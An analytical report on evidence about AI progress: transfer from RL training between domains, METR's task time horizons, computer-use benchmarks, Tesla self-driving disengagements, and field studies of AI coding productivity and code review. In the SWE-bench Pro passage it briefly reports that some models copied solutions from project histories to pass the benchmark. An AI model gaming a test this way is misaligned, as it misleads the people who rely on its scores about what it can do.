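Training on riddles about liars improved the model's mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. The riddles are unlikely to have taught the model algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining, the early stage when the model learned from a large body of text, included plenty of mathematics, and that almost any RL then brought this ability out. They suspect that pretraining included much less logic and puzzle material, which would leave training on other subjects with little ability in those areas to bring out. This would explain why transfer works in only one direction, though the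 study did not test the explanation by varying the pretraining data. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, by Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, also studies transfer from puzzles to mathematics, in a 7-billion-parameter model whose SFT and RL included no mathematics problems.

The gains in science should be interpreted more cautiously. Questions on the science test, GPQA, have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at around 10%, and the copies trained on mathematics and logic finished at 19.6% and 21.5%. Because these scores are still below chance, the copies may have learned to give more usable answers without learning to reason better about science.

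Yang and colleagues also trained models on two domains in succession. A model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but after further training on mathematics it scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. Training on mathematics, science and logic together largely avoided the problem. The mixed model scored 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, compared with 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1% for models trained only on the subject tested. Much of the forgetting therefore seems to come from leaving a subject out of later training, not from a basic conflict between the subjects.

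### The same lessons with opposite results

If transfer depends on what a model has already learned, two models should respond differently to the same training. The Berkeley researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 48,000 mathematics problems, using the same RL settings. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
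|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. On two of those eight, at least one model's score changed by less than a point, which could easily be noise, so six clearer cases remain.

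Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so the two models differed in more than their family. On planning and on common sense about time, the weaker model improved and the stronger one declined, which narrowed the gap between them. Their different starting points could explain this, but not the results on ToolUse or GPQA, where the model that was already ahead increased its lead.

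Small score changes are unreliable even when the base model is the same. Huan and colleagues found that RL slightly improved Qwen's scores on IFEval and HaluEval, but in the Berkeley study both scores fell by about 7 points after very similar training.

To explain such results, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* divides answering into two stages, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. On a coding question, for example, the model might compare every pair of numbers, or sort them and search the sorted list. The base model already has some probability of choosing each strategy, and RL raises the probability of the strategies that earned rewards.

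The new preference then carries over to questions that the model represents internally in a similar way, and the shift is larger when they overlap more with the training questions. The model does better on a new question if the preferred strategies also work there, and worse if the question needs a strategy that has become unlikely, even though the model may still be able to use it.

In an idealised version, where RL has run to completion and the model carries out every strategy perfectly, the result is a simple fraction:

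chance of success after RL = (base probability of favoured strategies that work on the new task) / (base probability of all favoured strategies)

As an invented example, suppose a base model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A and B both solve the training problems and C does not, so RL removes C and leaves A and B in their original 50:30 ratio. A model trained by SFT on solutions that all use A would lose both B and C. The table shows the chance of success on a new task that only one of the strategies can solve.

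| Strategy that works on the new task | Base model | After RL | After SFT on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 37.5% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% |

One reason imitation, or SFT, is riskier is that it preserves only the strategies the teacher showed, whereas RL can preserve any strategy that earns a reward. This also suggests that the match between teacher and student matters. In the Berkeley study, Qwen and Gemma both learned from solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. Imitation is sometimes better, though. Qwen scored 56.1% on GPQA after SFT, compared with 47.3% after RL.

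The researchers had another language model sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three strategies, but after RL all 16 answers used the same one. About 13% of the answers after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies could be new, or the base model could use them too rarely to show up in such a small sample.

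RL narrowed the choice of strategies, as the theory predicts, but the evidence that this causes forgetting is weak. The 240 questions came from six benchmarks on which Qwen's score had risen, and the researchers did not analyse Gemma's strategies. For the tasks where Qwen got worse, they give only individual examples. In one, which asked for facts about axolotls, the base model made one correct call to a software tool. The trained model made the same call, then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the call, which the grader marked as wrong. This looks more like a failure to stop than a poor choice of strategy.

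The researchers also let the models try each problem up to 1,024 times. On AIME 2024, RL more than doubled Qwen's success rate on the first attempt, from 15.7% to 33.5%. But the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% (27 problems) to 83% (25 problems). On BoxNet, a planning puzzle the base model rarely solved, that share rose from 34% to 51%. The AIME result depends on very few questions, but it fits the view that RL often makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally.

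### From small models to the largest ones

The models in these studies have 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the controlled RL runs are short. Huan and colleagues stopped after 140 training steps, and the Berkeley runs used 200 for most tests. Frontier developers train much larger models in many domains at once.

Forgetting probably does less harm under those conditions. Huan and colleagues audited versions of two SFT recipes with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and in both cases the larger model lost less on tasks that need little reasoning. Mixed training also protected earlier skills in experiments by Yang and colleagues, but it does not prevent all losses. When the Berkeley researchers added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's mathematics training, its scores in coding, mathematics and planning rose further, but those for using tools and following instructions fell slightly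 further.

Judging by the results from small models, progress in mathematics gives forecasters fair reason to expect some progress in coding, but only weak reason to expect it in law or medicine unless developers train for those subjects too.

Even within one experiment, performance is harder to predict outside the training domain. The Berkeley researchers fitted curves to the first 200 steps of RL and then continued the runs to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably.

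Some frontier developers publish results from their RL runs. Meta's account of its Muse Spark model, which the Berkeley study cites, reports that training scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount to the score. Those scores cover only the tasks the model was trained on, so they do not measure transfer.

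## Task lengths that AI can handle in different domains

Training experiments cover only small models, and a 60% score on a coding test can't be compared directly with a 60% score on a driving test. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares domains by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons on software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

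### From success rates to a horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long the successful ones take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch's index uses, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h / t)))

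Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software tasks, has about a 23% chance of completing a 240-minute task. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so log2(60 / 240) is −2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2). The last column of the table shows a simpler model, in which the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task.

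| Human time for the task | METR's curve | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 35% | 25% |
| 240 minutes | 23% | 6% |

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant-risk model, in which an AI agent's risk of failure stays the same throughout a task. He later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that the curve of success rate against task length can't show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent finds some four-hour tasks easy and others impossible, its average success rate will fall more slowly with length than the constant-risk model predicts, even if its risk never changes during a task.

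METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model's success varied widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, trying again may therefore not help.

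### Nine benchmarks compared

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and used a different method for Tesla's driving software. Some of the benchmarks published only an overall score for each model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the score.

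A hypothetical benchmark with three tasks, which take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes, shows the weakness of this shortcut. With an assumed slope of 0.6, an average score of 50% implies a horizon of 20 minutes, and 62% implies 40 minutes. A score of 90% implies more than six hours, although the longest task takes only 80 minutes. If the true slope were 1, the same 90% would imply less than three hours.

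Some of the human times were also rough estimates. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For competitive programming, he relied on his memory of how long such problems took him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR considers the result for any one benchmark noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

In mid-2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind the other three domains. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

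Over two years, these rates lead to very different horizons. The table starts from 100 minutes, a typical horizon in the faster group, and from 2 minutes, which is 50 times shorter.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | From 100 minutes | From 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4,096 times | 6,827 hours | 137 hours |
| 4 months | 64 times | 107 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 6 months | 16 times | 27 hours | 32 minutes |
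| 20 months | 2.3 times | 3.8 hours | 4.6 minutes |

In the first row, a model would go from handling under two hours of work to more than three working years. The range of two to six months is therefore too wide to support a forecast for any particular domain without better data on it.

### When longer tasks are no harder

The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. On tests of video understanding, METR used the length of the video as the length of the task and found almost no relationship between length and difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would not fall below 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long.

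Such a horizon would be a poor measure of the model's ability. A question about an hour-long film may be no more complicated than one about a short clip, and a person who can skip through the film doesn't need an hour to answer it. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of video length, METR used a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. GPT-4o-mini's success still had little or no relationship with the length of those parts.

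Price was not a good measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known fees. Higher-paying jobs should usually take more work, but the success of OpenAI's o1 model did not correlate significantly with the fee. METR found this surprising because the jobs resemble other software tests on which the method works. One of the horizon paper's lead authors wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why.

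METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for more than half of the models, the slope is below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. The link between task length and failure can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, the best models did little worse on slow questions than on quick ones, so their horizons in science are less certain than those of earlier models.

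Even where the method works, the choice of benchmarks may make progress across the economy look faster than it is. METR suspects that people tend to create benchmarks for domains where they expect progress within months. Benchmark tasks are also cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar ones. The nine benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

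Chess shows that task lengths in a single domain can be misleading. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) cites a speculative calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. Those programs were as narrow as AlphaGo, and skill did not transfer quickly even between games, since computers surpassed people at chess in 1997 but at Go only in 2016.

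### Computer use after the comparison

OSWorld, one of METR's two benchmarks for computer use, asks an agent to carry out small jobs in ordinary desktop programs, such as filling the background of an image with green. People take a median of about two minutes per task and complete about 72% of the tasks. In May 2025 the best system scored 42.5%, and Ho expected scores above 85% by the end of the year.

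Progress was fast, but slower than he expected. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies results from the OSWorld team's workbook of verified scores. The best result at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, from a system that made ten attempts at each task. Verified scores passed 85% in July 2026, when a system that could also write code reached 90.2%. Among general models that worked only through the screen, with a limit of 100 steps, scores rose from 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 in July 2025 to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026.

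Epoch AI found that only about 12% of OSWorld's tasks need more than 20 steps, so the benchmark can't show whether agents can do longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a harder successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old web portal. It must read the rules, match receipts to bank records, react to an email that arrives midway and ask the user about an inconsistency.

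The new benchmark has two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint (about 27 per task). The partial score gives credit for passing some of them. The table lists the two scores separately and shows who ran each test. It is based on lists by Steel.dev and, for Anthropic's own results, Vellum.

| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
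|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's authors | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The two full-completion results for Opus 5 differ by 8 points, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring models. The benchmark's August 2026 release changed some tasks and the grading, and Anthropic says it made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, not the share of jobs that Astra finishes.

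The share of tasks that models fully completed fell sharply as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the analysis fully completed any task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

Agents also failed for different reasons on the two benchmarks. In a sample of failures on the first OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. On OSWorld 2.0, agents handled the screen well but forgot instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final checks. Better vision probably helped agents with two-minute jobs but would not fix these problems.

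Claude Opus 4.8 has scores on both versions of OSWorld, which allows a rough test of METR's finding that computer use lags software by about two years. Assuming a slope of 0.6, its 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified would imply a horizon of about 13 minutes if every task took two minutes. Its 20.6% full completion on OSWorld 2.0 would imply about 20 minutes if every task took the median of 96 minutes. METR's software horizons were between 5 and 9 minutes for GPT-4o, from May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. By this estimate, computer use in mid-2026 was roughly where software had been in the second half of 2024, so METR's lag held up fairly well.

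This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The results on OSWorld 2.0's shorter tasks suggest a horizon of less than 12 minutes for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 suggests about an hour, assuming Anthropic's changes to the test did not affect the result. A steady lag would not show that better coding improved computer use, since developers buy training tasks for both.

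Few newer horizons are available outside software. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts the gap between computer use and software at 40 to 100 times, but takes this figure from METR's 2025 comparison. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, attributes the shortage partly to the fact that few benchmarks report how long people take. Researchers can compare scores without those times, but they need them to calculate a horizon.

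### Miles between interventions

METR treated driving differently because it has no list of tasks for a car to pass or fail. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers the car while a human driver supervises. Volunteers record their disengagements, the moments when they have to take over, on a public website called the FSD Community Tracker. A disengagement counts as critical if it involves a safety problem, such as avoiding an accident or stopping the car from running a red light.

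METR converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, with equal mileage in each setting. It also assumed a constant risk of failure, so the 50% horizon is the average time between disengagements multiplied by ln(2), or about 0.69.

Fortune (2025) reported in July that the tracker showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles for version 13.2.9, which Tesla had released in May. By METR's method, 340 miles is 8.5 hours of driving, and the horizon for critical disengagements is 5.9 hours. That was longer than the horizon of almost any software agent at the time, but it is far too short for a car without a driver, because about 6% of half-hour trips would still need the driver to prevent a safety problem.

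The software seems to have improved faster after METR's comparison. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* gives 395 miles between critical disengagements for version 13.2.9 and about 1,950 for version 14 in June 2026, or about 2.3 doublings in 13 months. Roth also fitted a trend that gives recent versions more weight, and found that the distance doubled about every 12 months (0.97 years), compared with METR's 20 months.

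The tracker's data are too unreliable to establish the rate. Roth's trend uses only six data points. An early build of version 14 appeared to reach 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, but that figure came from a few drives by people with early access, and it fell as more drivers joined. The results also depend on the mix of roads. In January 2025, Fortune reported that the latest version's city-only figure was 40 miles, up from 21 for the previous version. Drivers may also avoid using the software where they expect it to fail.

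Tesla's rate shouldn't be treated as the rate for self-driving as a whole either. METR thought Waymo, which runs a commercial driverless taxi service, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data needed to calculate its time horizon.

### A long horizon and a job

A model with an eight-hour horizon would fail about half of the tasks in METR's suite that take people eight hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a company can hand over any job that takes less than a day. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

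METR bases its human task times on people who are new to the task, whom it compares to a recent hire or a freelancer. They need longer than someone who already knows the project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may be unable to replace eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Ho similarly argues that a model can write an email in seconds but may lack context, such as what the sender agreed with the recipient at lunch or how the sender would want to decline an invitation.

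Most jobs also lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A later section covers tests on paid office work, which come closer to the conditions of most jobs.

Longer time horizons do not reduce human work proportionally. According to METR's January 2026 post, a better model may need help half as often, but its failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate the time saved, researchers would need field studies with detailed records, such as screen recordings of people working with the model.

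### The limit of METR's tasks

The tasks that METR uses to measure AI models are now too easy for the best ones. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured how long people take on only five of those 31, and used estimates for the rest. Errors in those estimates would distort the measured rate of recent progress.

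METR's new task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a wide 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Changing the tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR corrected a separate statistical mistake in March 2026, so these January figures are not final.

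When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model that strong fails too few of the tasks for METR to determine the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. Horizons at high reliability are just as hard to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

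The limit affects forecasts others make from METR's data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when models will reach horizons of a working week, month and year, and follows METR's rule of leaving out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. Its trend therefore excludes the strongest models, whose results would be most useful for checking whether growth has sped up or slowed.

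## Software development from coding tests to finished products

Software development faces fewer legal barriers than medicine or transport. A company generally doesn't need a permit to let its programmers use AI, or a trial before it releases their code. If AI writes good code and finished software is still slow to appear, the delay probably comes from the work itself or from a lack of interested users. Programmers also keep detailed records of their code changes, so researchers can trace the effect of AI from writing code to releasing an app.

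### Two tests that OpenAI abandoned

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Scores rose quickly at first, but in February 2026 OpenAI reported that accuracy had gone from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were at fault, it examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions.

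By those figures, at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty, so a model that fixed every problem might score as little as 84%. Evidence also suggested that models did better on problems they had seen in training. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points could therefore come from memorization as easily as from skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

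OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months later, in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Many of the tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

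Even a sound test of this kind leaves out the time a person spends explaining the job and checking the result.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR measured that time in a study of 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For most of the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.

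effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Because a coin flip decided whether AI could be used on each task, the two groups of tasks should differ only in access to AI, apart from chance differences. The programmers had to define each task before the coin flip, so they could not make AI look better by splitting one job into several.

The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

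The result is specific to the people and tools studied. The programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a Google trial from the summer of 2024 in which 96 engineers were about 21% faster with AI, though the confidence interval was wide. Those engineers all did the same assigned task, while METR's programmers worked on code they already knew well and probably needed less help with.

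METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning group (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new group (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks both estimates probably understate the time saved.

Programmers had come to rely on AI, which made the study difficult to run. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

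Random assignment can't correct for this, because people make these choices before tasks are assigned. Suppose a programmer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two five-hour tasks that AI cuts to one hour each. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut the total from 26 hours to 17.2, a saving of 34%. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

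METR notes that only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to have been missing, which limits the error. But some participants also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) also runs surveys, but they are no easy substitute. It warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and in the first trial the programmers' own estimate was wrong by 39 percentage points.

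### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI to take part, but researchers then need another way to estimate what would have happened without it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

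The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. That increase reflects everything else that changed at the company too, so the researchers also used difference-in-differences. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 35% and those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be 1.35 / 1.10, an increase of about 23%.

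This comparison works if the output of developers who adopted AI would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. But developers chose when to start using AI, and one who started just as a busy project began would look more productive partly because of the project.

The main estimate is that AI, at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than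 about the size of the increase.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers could not measure how much the added code accomplished.

The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from noise. METR's first trial used mature projects, so its slowdown conflicts with this company's results less than the headline figures suggest.

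### Twice as much work for each reviewer

By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

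The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The figures are approximate because the shares and the volume may not start from exactly the same months.

| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

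People were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold.

Review also became slower. Before the surge, 90% of the merged pull requests that received written comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because the company was carefully reviewing a smaller share of its changes.

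He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These checks would miss many faults that surface later, as well as code that is hard to maintain. The lighter review saved reviewers' time, but nobody yet knows how much harm it will do to the company's software.

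Not all other organisations have cut back on review in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before AI agents came into use. The share for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. Reviewers did, however, write fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of pull request.

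### From written code to released software

The company's records stop when a developer merges the code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work past that point, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that work alone on a task and return the result.

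The researchers paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because someone from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would hide part of its effect. They also required both developers to be active on the matching date, since people tend to try new tools when they are busy. As a check, they applied the method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a 23% rise in saved changes, compared with 109% for AI agents that work alongside a developer.

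The table shows the combined effect of all three generations, from 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Level compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a search box to an app. The agent may write hundreds of lines in minutes, which the developer saves as a few commits and submits in one pull request. A colleague still has to review it, and the team has to decide when to release a new version. In the study, commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

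Part of the shrinkage may come from how the stages are measured. AI often writes longer code than a person would, which inflates the first row. Counts of projects and releases also miss extra work done within each one. The rows cover different people too, because the estimate for releases includes only developers who had published one in the 11 weeks before adoption. They are probably more active than most, and active developers gained less in percentage terms. Agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. However, the researchers report that the gains shrink from stage to stage at every level of activity.

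To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete results. Suppose output at one stage rises to A times its old level, while people put the same effort as before into the next stage. Output at the next stage then rises to G times its old level:

G = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on work arriving from the previous stage. The exponent of −3 comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for human effort in later stages. Autocomplete raised the number of lines of code to 3.28 times its old level, so the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Applying the formula four more times gives 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10.

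Even if autocomplete produced unlimited code, the formula would give only 1.09 times as many releases. Like Amdahl's law, it limits how much a faster first step can achieve, and in this model autocomplete had almost reached that limit. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, more than the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, so they probably also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it assumes that people do not shift their effort to the stages where work is piling up.

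The two research teams differ on why the gains grew over time. He and colleagues link the growth to developers' accumulated use of the tools, but could not separate this from the arrival of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code soon after its release. Its effect on their commits declined, levelled off, and then rose sharply when the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025. Developers who took up autocomplete in 2022, when its underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. Better models therefore probably explain much of the later growth. The effect of 2026's newest models could be larger than these figures, since the developers in the study had all adopted their tools by the end of 2025.

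### Review, testing or demand

The evidence for review as a bottleneck is the most direct, because the company's records show when each pull request arrived and how long it waited. But review limited output only as long as the company insisted on it. Once more changes could go through with an AI check or a quick approval, the company reached its target. Managers can also move people to the stages that are short of them, as Demirer recommends in an interview with Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

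There is much less evidence on testing. Demirer and colleagues suggest that developers still have to test and polish their software and adapt it to what customers want, which would help explain why releases rose less than pull requests. They did not measure the time spent on these tasks, and He and colleagues had no release records. A shortage of testers would produce much the same pull request and release counts as a shortage of good ideas for new products.

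To measure demand, Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Android apps had been declining, but recovered from about 42,000 a month in January 2025 to 60,000 in mid-2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased. But total use of each month's new products in their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores, measured by ratings for iPhone apps and downloads for the others. Unlike the comparison of matched developers, these are trends for whole stores, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused.

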